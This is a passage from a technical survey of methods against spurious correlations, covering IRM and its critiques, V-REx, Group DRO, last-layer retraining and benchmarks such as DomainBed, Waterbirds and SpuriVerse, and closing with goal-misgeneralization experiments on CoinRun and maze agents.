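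Arjovsky and colleagues contrast IRM, which is meant to discover unknown invariances, with convolutional networks and altered images, which enforce invariances the engineer already knows about. The robot's designers therefore don't need to suspect the north wall, but they do need data from at least two buildings that differ in how often the box stands there, and they need to keep each building's data separate. Splitting one dataset arbitrarily won't work, because random halves have the same correlations, and splitting on the wrong variable can create new spurious correlations or destroy the stable one.

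### More environments than spurious dimensions

Two environments were enough when colour was the only spurious feature. Real inputs have many features that could serve as proxies, and the number of environments has to increase with the number of such features.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for linear models. If the input has d dimensions and the representation keeps r of them, about d − r + d/r environments suffice, provided that they differ enough for each to add new information. With d = 100 and r = 10, that is about 100 environments. The researchers call the theorem pessimistic because two environments sufficed in their experiments, and they could not prove a version for nonlinear models.

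Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a sharper threshold for classification. In their model, each environment supplies unlimited data. The intended features have the same relationship to the label in every environment, while each of d_s spurious dimensions has a mean that depends on both the label and the environment. Let E be the number of training environments, and suppose the input is a linear mixture of all these features.

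- If E > d_s, every linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint uses only the intended features, apart from degenerate cases.
- If E ≤ d_s and no environment's averages are a combination of the others', some representation uses spurious features, still satisfies the constraint, and has a lower training error than the best predictor based on the intended features alone.

In the second situation, perfect optimization makes things worse, because the solution with the lowest objective relies on spurious features.

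The proof constructs a mixture of unstable features that is stable in training. Suppose the digits have two spurious features, colour and stroke thickness, each measured with random noise of variance 1. When the label is +1, colour averages 2 and thickness 1 in one environment, and these averages are swapped in the other. When the label is −1, all the signs reverse. Neither feature is stable by itself, but their sum averages 3 in both environments when the label is +1. The best weight on the sum is therefore the same in both, and IRM's constraint permits it. If the two correlations reverse after training, the sum will usually indicate the wrong label.

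A third environment in which both features average 2 would reveal this, since their sum averages 4 there. No other mixture of the two features would satisfy the constraint in all three environments either. In general, a mixture of d_s features has d_s adjustable numbers, and each environment adds an equation they must satisfy. The constraint rules out every spurious mixture only when there are more equations than adjustable numbers.

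Rosenfeld and colleagues show that with E ≤ d_s there is also a permitted predictor that uses only the spurious features. It beats the best invariant predictor in every training environment where the spurious mixture is informative enough.

### Nonlinear models

With a flexible neural network, even a large number of environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the intended features near the training environments and whatever ordinary training would use everywhere else. Since almost no training cases fall outside the region near the training environments, the IRM penalty on this predictor is tiny and shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious dimensions grows. Telling this predictor apart from the right one could take exponentially many training cases.

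This predictor gives the same output as the ordinary one on nearly every input in any test environment far enough from the training ones. If the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough, its error rate can exceed 97%. A robot with this kind of predictor would fetch the red box in buildings like the two it was trained in and go to the north wall in all others.

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that in the nonlinear case IRM generalizes only if the training environments roughly cover the range of possible ones, and that ordinary training would then do about as well. This seems too strong a conclusion about practice. Their theorem shows that a bad predictor can score well on the objective, but not that training finds it. The network in the coloured-digits experiment also extrapolated from environments with 90% and 80% agreement to one with 10%. But that experiment had only one spurious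 feature, and nobody has shown that training reliably avoids the bad solutions when there are thousands.

### A failure of the practical penalty

Kamath and colleagues found a different problem, which additional environments don't fix. IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying all predictions by one number would help, and some predictors pass this check without being stable.

In their example, shape is right 90% of the time everywhere. Colour is right 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% at test. The full two-level objective selects the predictor that outputs 0.8 times the shape. The version with a single multiplier selects one that outputs 0.96 when shape and colour both point to +1, but only 0.29 when shape points to +1 and colour to −1. All the predictors here give the same yes-or-no answers and differ only in confidence, but the errors at test are quite different:

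| Predictor | 80% environment | 75% environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM objective | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Single-multiplier version | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The single-multiplier version depends on colour even more than ordinary training does. When shape and colour both point to +1, the average label is about 0.95 in one training environment and 0.93 in the other, so a flexible classifier would adjust that output separately in each. A single multiplier scales all the outputs together, and the corrections for cases where shape and colour agree cancel out the corrections for cases where they disagree.

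More environments don't help because the slope is a linear function of how often colour disagrees with the label. If the slope is zero at two different rates, it is zero at every rate. The unstable predictor therefore passes the check in every environment of this family, and training selects it as long as colour is fairly reliable in the training environments.

In experiments with coloured digit images and the same percentages, IRMv1 and ordinary training performed about equally well at test time. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer when the network processed shape and colour separately, which made the experiment more like the two-signal calculation.

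With finite data, random variation makes every correlation differ slightly between samples, so usually no useful predictor is exactly stable. When Kamath and colleagues imitated sampling noise by shifting the percentages in three training environments by half a point or less, the only predictor that met the strict constraint was one that always outputs zero. λ therefore has to be large enough to stop the model from relying on colour, but not so large that the model ignores every feature, and they knew of no principled way to choose it.

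### Risk extrapolation and related penalties

Other researchers have proposed different penalties for the same purpose. One of the simplest, V-REx, comes from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, which appeared before the critiques by Rosenfeld, Kamath and their colleagues. It penalizes differences in error between environments:

λ · Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ) + Σₑ Rᵉ,

where R¹ to Rᵐ are the errors in the m training environments and Var is their variance. For the colour predictor in the worked example, the errors are 0.185 and 0.325, with a variance of 0.0049. For the shape predictor the variance is zero.

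The name comes from extrapolating equal errors beyond the training range. As colour's agreement with the label falls from 90% to 80%, the colour predictor's error rises by 0.14, and it keeps rising linearly to 1.305 at 10% agreement. A predictor with the same error at 90% and 80% also has that error at 10%. This extrapolation holds only if the test environment differs from the training environments in the same respect as they differ from each other.

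V-REx reached 68.7% in the test environment on the coloured digits, using the same settings as IRM, which had been tuned on the test set. It beat IRM more clearly when the environments also differed in the mix of digits or shades. In one comparison of 340 random settings per condition, IRM never did better than chance when the environments differed most, while V-REx did in 2% to 24% of trials.

V-REx has an opposite weakness, which is that it handles unequal noise worse than IRM does. If one environment is harder than another, even the right predictor has unequal errors. Suppose one of the two buildings is dark and the robot's camera often fails there. V-REx would penalize a robot that correctly seeks the red box in both buildings, and could push it to do worse in the bright one.

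*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) proposes a "reciprocal twin" of IRM's condition to address the failures of IRMv1. But a new penalty doesn't necessarily reduce the number of environments required. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their theorems, including the nonlinear one, to V-REx and several similar objectives.

### Getting by with fewer environments

Stronger assumptions about the data reduce the number of environments needed. The method in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) needs fewer when there are more than two classes. It compares how the average features of each class move between environments, since only spurious features move. With k classes, each additional environment reveals up to k directions instead of one, so ⌈d_s/k⌉ + 1 environments suffice, where the brackets mean rounding up.

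Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, reduce the number to the order of log d_s. They assume that the spread of the spurious features, and the way they vary together, contains independent random variation in each environment. Their algorithm works in rounds:

1. Take a small batch of environments that no earlier round has used.
2. Find the largest set of feature combinations whose spread, given the label, is the same across the batch.
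3. Discard the rest, and repeat until only as many dimensions remain as there are intended ones.

A spurious combination may match across one batch of environments by luck, but it is unlikely to match again in a fresh batch. Each round removes a constant fraction of the spurious dimensions. If that fraction were half, removing 1,000 dimensions would take about ten rounds. The environments must be used in separate batches, because matching all of them at once could leave a mixture that suits that particular collection, as in the example of colour and stroke thickness.

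| Method | Environments for 100 spurious dimensions | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| IRM (Rosenfeld and colleagues) | 101 | Input is a linear mixture of the features |
| *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, ten classes | 11 | Spurious averages move differently for different classes |
| Chen and colleagues | Proportional to log 100, up to further factors | Spurious features vary randomly between environments |

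Chen and colleagues prove that even under their assumption of random variation, ordinary training and IRM can both fail unless there are more environments than spurious dimensions. They also mention an algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments, but describe it as extremely brittle because it depends on the exact form of their data model.

Iterative feature matching relies on a stricter assumption than IRM. It requires the intended features to have the same distribution in every environment, given the label, while IRM only requires their relationship to the label to be stable. If one of the robot's buildings stores larger red boxes than the other, a method that matches distributions might discard box size, even though size helps identify the box. The algorithm also needs the number of intended dimensions as an input, which designers would rarely know.

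### Tests on text in 2026

Over seven years, these penalties have produced disappointing results overall. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) note in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that penalty-based versions of IRM often fail to outperform well-tuned ordinary training. The theory suggests that their success depends on how well the environments expose the proxy, and recent experiments on text support that.

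In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRMv1 on three text-classification tasks, each with three kinds of artificial shortcut. One kind was an inserted word that matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and never at test time. IRMv1 beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of task and shortcut, by between 7 and 58 percentage points. When the task was to judge whether book reviews were helpful, the inserted word cut ordinary training to 11.7% accuracy, while IRMv1 reached 67.2%. On data like the training data, IRMv1 was 2 to 12 points less accurate, because it gave up a feature that does predict the label there.

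They also varied the gap between the two environments. With no gap, IRMv1 did no better than ordinary training. A small gap was often enough to start shifting the classifier away from the shortcut, and larger gaps tended to help more.

Results were mixed when the shortcuts were less artificial. In a task of identifying professions from biographies, the person's gender matched the typical gender of the profession in 99% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none at test. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy rose from 43% with ordinary training to 79% with IRMv1. In film reviews where actors' names correlated with the verdict, a moderate penalty raised test accuracy by less than a percentage point. A stronger penalty reduced the accuracy lost to misleading names from 19 points to 5, but lowered overall accuracy from 73.9% to 70.4%.

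Two features of the design favoured IRMv1. First, Grunenwald and colleagues built the environments so that the shortcut's strength would differ between them. Naturally occurring sources may not differ in this way, and the researchers cite a study by Dranker and colleagues (2021) in which IRM brought limited benefits when the environments were different genres of text. Second, Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a single linear layer on a frozen language model, which left little room to memorize exceptions. They warn that a fully trained network might satisfy the penalty without generalizing any better.

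### Invariance and agents' goals

No one appears to have tested an invariance penalty on a goal misgeneralization task. Arjovsky and colleagues suggested treating reinforcement-learning episodes as environments, and others have since applied invariance to agents, but not where a proxy goal competed with the intended one. For example, *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2023) applies the IRM objective to agents that copy demonstrations. Studies of goal misgeneralization have used other methods. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared regret-based training with domain randomization, and a remedy for the coin-collecting agent in *CoinRun* (2023) lets the agent learn from images of the test levels, without their rewards.

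*Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) comes closest. The method gives each training domain (the paper's word for environment) its own policy, and the agent acts on the average of these policies. Training updates each policy in turn to increase the averaged policy's reward in that domain. When no such update can increase the reward further, the averaged policy is, under mild conditions, optimal in every domain, as IRM requires.

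In one experiment, an agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. It trained with red and green keys and was then tested with grey ones. It earned an average reward of 0.85 in the test, against 0.80 for an agent given standard training, whose results varied much more between runs. But the key's colour was an irrelevant detail that didn't point to another goal, so an agent that fails with a grey key may just be failing to recognize it.

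Another of their experiments shows how far this kind of bias can substitute for diversity. An agent controlled a simulated system using sensor readings that included the system's true state and 1,000 distracting readings, which each domain scrambled differently. Lower costs are better, and the best achievable cost was 32.1.

| Training domains | Ordinary gradient descent | Invariant policy optimization |
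|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7 | 78.8 |
| 3 | 90.0 | 64.8 |
| 5 | 78.6 | 52.3 |
| 10 | 68.8 | 43.2 |

The invariant method did better with three domains than ordinary training did with ten. Both kept improving as the number of domains grew, and the invariant method improved at least as much. V-REx also beat ordinary training and IRM on two simulated control tasks with spurious features added to the agent's observations.

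These results may not carry over to goals. In the coloured digits, colour predicts the training labels better than shape, so ordinary training favours colour and IRM has to counteract that. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct and the intended goal already earns the highest return. Any robot that succeeds in every training episode is optimal in both buildings and satisfies IRM's constraint, whether it learned to fetch the red box or learned to go to the north wall and memorized the exceptions. Arjovsky and colleagues expect ordinary training to be especially useful when a perfect predictor exists, though it may need data from many environments.

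An invariance penalty might still help when training leaves some error. Suppose the box is away from the north wall in 1% of episodes in one building and 3% in the other. A robot that pursues the proxy loses only 2% of its return on average, and training could easily leave that loss in place. The variance of the loss between the buildings is 0.0001, so V-REx with λ = 1,000 would add a penalty of 0.1, five times the average loss. But that penalty comes from a difference of only two percentage points. If a robot with the right goal drops the box in 3% of episodes, chance alone typically produces a difference of about one point with 500 episodes per building.

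## Image and text classifiers compared on the same data

Researchers have compared the two remedies most directly on classifiers. They can give every method the same images, network and tuning budget, then count errors on the images where the proxy predicts the wrong label.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a widely used test suite, in 2020. It contains seven image datasets, each divided into several domains. Two contain handwritten digits, coloured in one and rotated in the other. The other five show objects or animals, and their domains differ in style, setting or origin. In each test, researchers train a network on all domains but one and measure its accuracy on the remaining one. For example, a network might train on photographs, paintings and sketches and then classify cartoons.

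They compared ordinary training (ERM) with eight specialized algorithms, including IRM, Group DRO with domains as its groups, and several methods that push a network to produce similar features in every domain. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. For each algorithm and test domain, they chose among 20 random settings in three different ways:

- by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains
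- by leaving out one training domain at a time and measuring accuracy there
- by accuracy on images from the test domain, which a real designer wouldn't have

| Basis for choosing settings | ERM, all datasets | Best specialized method, all datasets | ERM, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| One training domain left out | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
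| Test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ERM's overall average by more than a point. On four of the datasets, ERM also beat the best published averages, by 0.8 to 2 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that this was due to a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, and they note that other methods might also gain from these changes.

This is limited evidence about proxies, because in every dataset except the coloured digits, a new domain changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to their labels. A network that fails on cartoons may never have learned what a cartoon dog looks like, which is more a lack of ability than a case of following a proxy. Only the coloured digits have a known proxy whose correlation with the label reverses, and there, how the settings were chosen mattered more than which algorithm was used. When settings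 were chosen using validation images from the training domains, all nine algorithms scored between 51.5% and 52.0%, probably because those images contain the same spurious correlation as the training images, as *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) suggests.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that, on the same digits, the effect of adding a fourth domain depended on how often colour agreed with the label in that domain. At 70% agreement, the algorithms still did much worse in the reversed domain than in the others. At 20% agreement, when most of the new images were separating examples, accuracy became similar across domains.

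In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison for data that combine video, sound, text or vibration readings. They trained 7,402 networks and concluded that specialized methods offer only marginal gains over ERM. Some gains were larger, such as in diagnosing motor faults, where the best method scored 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. But the method that did best on kitchen videos with sound came last on motor faults, so a designer could not have known which method to pick. Networks trained directly on the target domain reached 99.9% on motor faults, so the best specialized method achieved just over a quarter of the improvement over ERM that target data would have given.

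### Waterbirds

Waterbirds is a dataset with a single, known proxy. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or land. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the proxy. In training, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background:

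| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

That makes 240 separating examples among 4,795 images. Some later papers swap the two kinds of bird when they list these counts. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups. Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary network had an average accuracy of 97.3%, with the groups weighted as in training, but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

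The validation set has balanced backgrounds too. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports that it has 1,199 images, so about 600 are separating examples, more than twice as many as in the training set. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds to make comparisons more stable.

### Group DRO and regularization

Group DRO, which minimizes the worst group's error, works as follows on Waterbirds:

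1. Assign every training image to one of the four groups, which requires a label for its background as well as for its bird.
2. Give each group a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
3. Draw an image, increase its group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the network's loss on that image, and rescale the weights.
4. Update the network on the image, scaling the update by the group's weight, and repeat from step 3.

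Groups with high losses therefore gain influence. With standard settings, this raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% on Waterbirds but left it at 41.1% on CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and gender is the proxy.

Large networks can memorize all their training images, including the 56 waterbirds on land. When they do, the loss in every group is close to zero, so reweighting the groups has almost no effect.

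Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the network from fitting everything. They either made the penalty on squared weights 10,000 times as strong or ended training after a single pass through the data. Worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds changed a great deal:

| Regularization | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% |

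When a network can't fit every image, the training objective determines where the remaining errors fall. Ordinary training leaves them in the small groups, since a group of 56 images barely affects an average over all 4,795. Under the strong penalty, ordinary training classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so Group DRO's success on the rare training images carried over to new ones. As a result, the penalty lowered worst-group test accuracy by 39 points under ordinary training and raised it by 8 points under Group DRO.

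Small groups still had the largest gap between training and test accuracy. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a tunable constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

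The group labels don't have to be exact. In one CelebA experiment, the researchers replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the correct groups were used and 37.8% for ordinary training under the same penalty. A designer who suspects several features can get much of the benefit if one of them is closely related to the real proxy.

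### Weighting common images less, or discarding them

Upweighting is simpler than Group DRO and draws from each group equally often throughout training. In Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with upweighting and 91.4% with Group DRO. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words like "never" are a proxy for contradiction. Upweighting did worse than ordinary training there, at 64.8% compared with 66.4%, while Group DRO reached 77.7%. Fixed weights seem to have overemphasized the rarest group at the expense of the others, whereas Group DRO lowers a group's relative weight once its loss is comparatively low.

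On Waterbirds, as on CelebA, upweighting worked worse in large models that memorized the rare images. In Sagawa and colleagues' 2020 experiments, these models misclassified at least 42.4% of images in the group on which each did worst, compared with 26.6% for a small model.

Subsampling Waterbirds until the groups are equal in size leaves 56 images per group, or 224 in all, which is less than 5% of the training set. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues compared this with other methods in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. The last column shows the average over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, in which a network has to classify online comments as toxic or not.

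| Method | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Average over four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 73.5% |
| Upweighting | 87.6% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling | 89.1% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 80.5% |

On Waterbirds, training on 224 images worked at least as well as any method that used all 4,795, though the differences among the three balancing methods are within the margin of error. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so it didn't have to learn to recognize shapes and textures from 224 images. Group DRO's higher average comes mostly from MultiNLI.

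Ordinary training's 85.5% is surprisingly high compared with the 60.0% and 63.7% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for the same type of network and the same dataset, most likely because of tuning. Idrissi and colleagues tried more settings and kept the version of each network that did best on the worst validation group. When they selected by average validation accuracy instead, which requires no group labels, every method's four-dataset average fell by 10 to 24 points. Group DRO's average fell to 65.6%, well below the 73.5% for ordinary training with group labels in the validation set, so group labels helped more in choosing a network than in training one.

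### Retraining the last layer

Separating examples are useful for choosing among networks, and they might also help in choosing among the features inside one network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, first checked whether ordinary networks learn the intended feature. They trained one network on a version of Waterbirds with no separating examples, in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, accuracy rose to 94%, almost the same as the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced backgrounds. The first network could recognize the birds almost as well as the second, but its output depended too heavily on the background.

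Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, leaves those features alone and changes how the network combines them:

1. Train a network on all the training data in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer.
3. Take a set of images with equal numbers from each group, and train a new last layer on them, with a penalty that favours using few features.

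Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced images from the validation set. The table combines their results with Sagawa and colleagues' results for upweighting and Group DRO, and Idrissi and colleagues' results for subsampling. It also includes Just Train Twice, which infers the groups, for comparison.

| Method | Group labels in training set | Group labels in validation set | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
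|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | No | 74.9% |
| Just Train Twice | No | For tuning | 86.7% |
| Upweighting | Yes | For tuning | 88.0% |
| Subsampling | Yes | For tuning | 89.1% |
| Group DRO | Yes | For tuning | 91.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | No | For tuning and training | 92.9% |

Differences of a few points between separately tuned methods mean little. It matters more that last-layer retraining matched Group DRO without any group labels on the training images, but it also trained on separating examples that the other methods used only for tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such examples should train on them. That seems right in practice, but because last-layer retraining had this extra training data, its extra accuracy doesn't come from a better inductive bias alone.

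The Waterbirds networks had also trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, which is easy to learn, and the bottom half showed something harder to learn. When the digit always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer could still recover the bottom half if it showed other digits or clothing, but not reliably if it showed cars and trucks. When 1% of the training images broke the correlation, a new last layer could recover even cars and trucks almost perfectly. A network may therefore need a few examples that break the correlation to learn a difficult feature at all, as well as to rely on it.

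A new last layer can't separate features that the network has mixed together. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied last-layer retraining to photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, nearly half the benign cases had coloured patches on the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. Some of the network's internal units responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one, and a last layer can only increase or reduce such a unit's influence as a whole.

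### Whether the rankings carry over

Rankings of algorithms on Waterbirds don't necessarily apply to other data. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, and found that the algorithms helped with some kinds of shift but not others. They also found that choosing settings by accuracy on the worst *class*, which requires no group labels, worked surprisingly well.

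In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) analysed the published results and found that last-layer retraining ranked first on Waterbirds but second to last on NICO++, another image dataset. To explain such disagreements, they measured how much of a dataset's difficulty comes from its spurious correlation. They trained one network normally and another with rare groups upweighted, then compared the probability each gave to the correct labels in the worst group. Their score K is the logarithm of the ratio, and is positive if the upweighted network does better. K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. NICO++ is hard for other reasons, so removing reliance on a proxy helps little there. Bell and colleagues advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark whose K is closest to that of one's own data.

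Recent regularizers still depend on group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* reports that regularizing a network's internal representations gave the best worst-group accuracy on four image datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. But its main comparison is among methods that use group labels in both training and validation, so it shows that regularization can add to the benefit of group labels, not that it can replace them. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts eight existing methods by the labels they need. Only three use no group labels, and one of those is ordinary training.

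For text, a language model can now supply the group labels. In *UNMASK* (2026), Ravuru and Srivastava had one propose shortcuts as short computer tests, such as whether a sentence contains a certain word. They kept the tests that predicted a label in two separate samples, then edited examples to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning, and checked whether the classifier's answer changed. The surviving tests sorted the training examples into groups for last-layer retraining. This reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% on CivilComments, the same as with human labels. The designers didn't have to know the proxy in advance, but the data still had to contain examples where the proxy didn't predict the label, and the proxy had to be simple enough to express as a test on the text.

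### Pretraining and SpuriVerse

Most of these networks were pretrained on large, general datasets, which makes it hard to tell how much of their robustness comes from the methods. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition of the task doesn't address pretraining. A pretrained network may already have learned features that help in the supposedly unseen domain.

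In UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava trained two language classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same sentence pairs. BERT relied on nine of the ten shortcuts they tested and RoBERTa on six. The two have nearly the same architecture, but RoBERTa's developers pretrained it for longer and on more text. Broader pretraining may have made RoBERTa less dependent on shortcuts, although a comparison of two models can't establish this.

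The content of the pretraining images also matters. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture, while people use shape. Kirichenko and colleagues list results for images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. An ordinary ImageNet network classified by shape in 21.4% of its decisions. A network trained only on repainted images, whose textures no longer indicated the object, did so in 81.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary images was 60.3%, compared with 76.0% for the ordinary network. Training on both sets kept accuracy at 74.6% but raised the use of shape only to 34.7%. Adding many separating examples can thus have only a modest effect if the training set still includes the original data, in which the proxy works.

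Very broad pretraining also did not eliminate shortcuts in models that answer questions about images. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected photographs about which OpenAI's GPT-4o had given wrong answers. They kept those where a misleading feature seemed responsible, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. To check each case, they generated images with and without the feature, and kept the case only if at least one of three models did 30 percentage points worse on the images with it. This left 124 types of spurious correlation, each with one photograph and ten generated images.

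All 15 models they tested scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing on the photographs, and between 64% and 85% on ordinary images. The low scores are partly a result of choosing questions that a strong model had gotten wrong. The fine-tuning experiment is more informative. Yang and colleagues trained two models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on some types and tested them on photographs of others:

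| Fine-tuning images | Llama, unseen types | Llama, ordinary images | Qwen, unseen types | Qwen, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Misleading photographs | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Misleading generated images | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Misleading generated and ordinary | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

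Training on generated images roughly doubled accuracy on unseen types but reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 14 to 17 points. Another experiment varied the share of training images that came from misleading types while keeping the total number of images constant. As the number of types grew, accuracy on unseen types rose and accuracy on ordinary images fell.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring shortcuts and looking at the whole scene. But the models may instead have learned to reject the obvious answer, the one based on the most prominent feature, because it is wrong in every misleading image. That rule would also improve accuracy on unseen types of misleading images, and would reduce it on ordinary images, where the obvious answer is usually right. Adding ordinary images to the training data makes the rule less successful in training, and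 it did reduce the loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Similarly, a robot trained only in rooms where the red box is away from the north wall might learn to go anywhere but the north wall.

### From features to goals

Classifier experiments show which feature determines an answer, but a goal also has to guide a long series of actions. Low worst-group accuracy could mean either that a system pursued a proxy or that it was incompetent, so a study of goals also has to check what a robot did when it failed.

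Results from last-layer retraining suggest that a robot trained to fetch the red box could learn to recognize both the box and the north wall, even if the two always appeared together. Finding a "red box" feature inside its network would then be weak evidence about its goal. The network trained on Waterbirds without examples that separated bird from background could recognize the birds, but still relied mostly on the background when the two conflicted.

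Classifiers also process every training image regardless of how they answer. The network in Waterbirds processes all 56 images of waterbirds on land in every pass through the data, whereas a robot's behaviour affects what it observes. If the robot heads straight for the north wall and the episode ends there, it may never observe the red box by the south door or the reward for fetching it. The same share of separating examples could therefore help an agent less than a classifier. However, a game can generate new levels indefinitely, which makes the exceptions harder to memorize, and an agent's regret can identify the levels where a proxy fails without human labels.

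## Game-playing agents trained with different shares of separating levels

Computer games let researchers control how often the intended goal and the proxy call for different behavior. A program generates the levels, so experimenters can move the reward in 2% or 0.01% of them and leave everything else unchanged. They can also watch where the agent goes, which helps them distinguish an agent that pursues a proxy from one that is stuck.

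### CoinRun

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, where a step is one action. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places at test time, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

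An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it by accident sometimes. Langosco and colleagues measured how often this happens by making the coin invisible. Agents trained with the coin always at the end touched visible coins more often than this baseline, so the coin may have had some effect on them. But Shah and colleagues, who repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, found that their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

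Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed at random in some share of the training levels. Randomizing the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier account of the work, includes the same kind of graph, which one commenter read as showing that 2% cut the failures to about a third. With 100,000 levels, 2% is 2,000, but somewhat fewer separate the two goals, because a randomly placed coin may lie where the agent would run anyway.

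In CoinRun, about 2% was enough for a large improvement, but a smaller share might also work, since 2% was the smallest they tried above zero. The commenter also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as randomly placed coins became more common. This may be because looking for a coin is harder than running right.

### Moving the reward a short distance

Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find a piece of cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere at test time, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the corner, and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. Performance on mazes with the cheese in any position improved as the region grew, but the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

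Even a small region produces many separating levels. If the cheese is equally likely to be on any of nine squares in the upper right, it is away from the corner square in eight levels out of nine. These levels rule out "go to the corner square", but not "go to the upper right and look for cheese there".

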